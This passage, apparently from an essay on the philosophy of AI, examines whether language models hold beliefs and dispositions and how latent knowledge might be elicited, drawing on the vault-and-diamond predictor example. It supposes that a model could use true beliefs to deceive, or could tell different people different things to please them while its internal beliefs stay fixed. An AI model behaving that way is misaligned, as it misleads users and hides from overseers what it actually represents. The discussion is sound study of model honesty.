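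It is hard to test in general whether a model uses its beliefs, because how it uses them depends on what it is trying to do. True beliefs help an honest model inform people and a dishonest one deceive them, so the same belief can lead to opposite outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be during a conversation. This question matters more now that Lampinen's team has found truth signals that reversed partway through one.

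Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires involve. They find strong evidence of representation under each of the main philosophical theories they consider. They do not fully answer whether models tag sentences as true and use those tags, and they regard it as unsettled whether models have the dispositions to act.

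Coding agents are some of the best evidence for such dispositions, because they break a large task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But their goals come from a user's instructions, and they usually start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability, since a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people while its beliefs stay the same.

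If that second reply is right, chatbots already resemble the human simulator, and there is a gap between what they represent and what they output. Even if it is wrong, there could still be something to elicit. The predictor in the vault has no desires and isn't trying to deceive anyone, but to report whether the diamond is there, we need only find a state that depends on the diamond's location and that the predictor uses.
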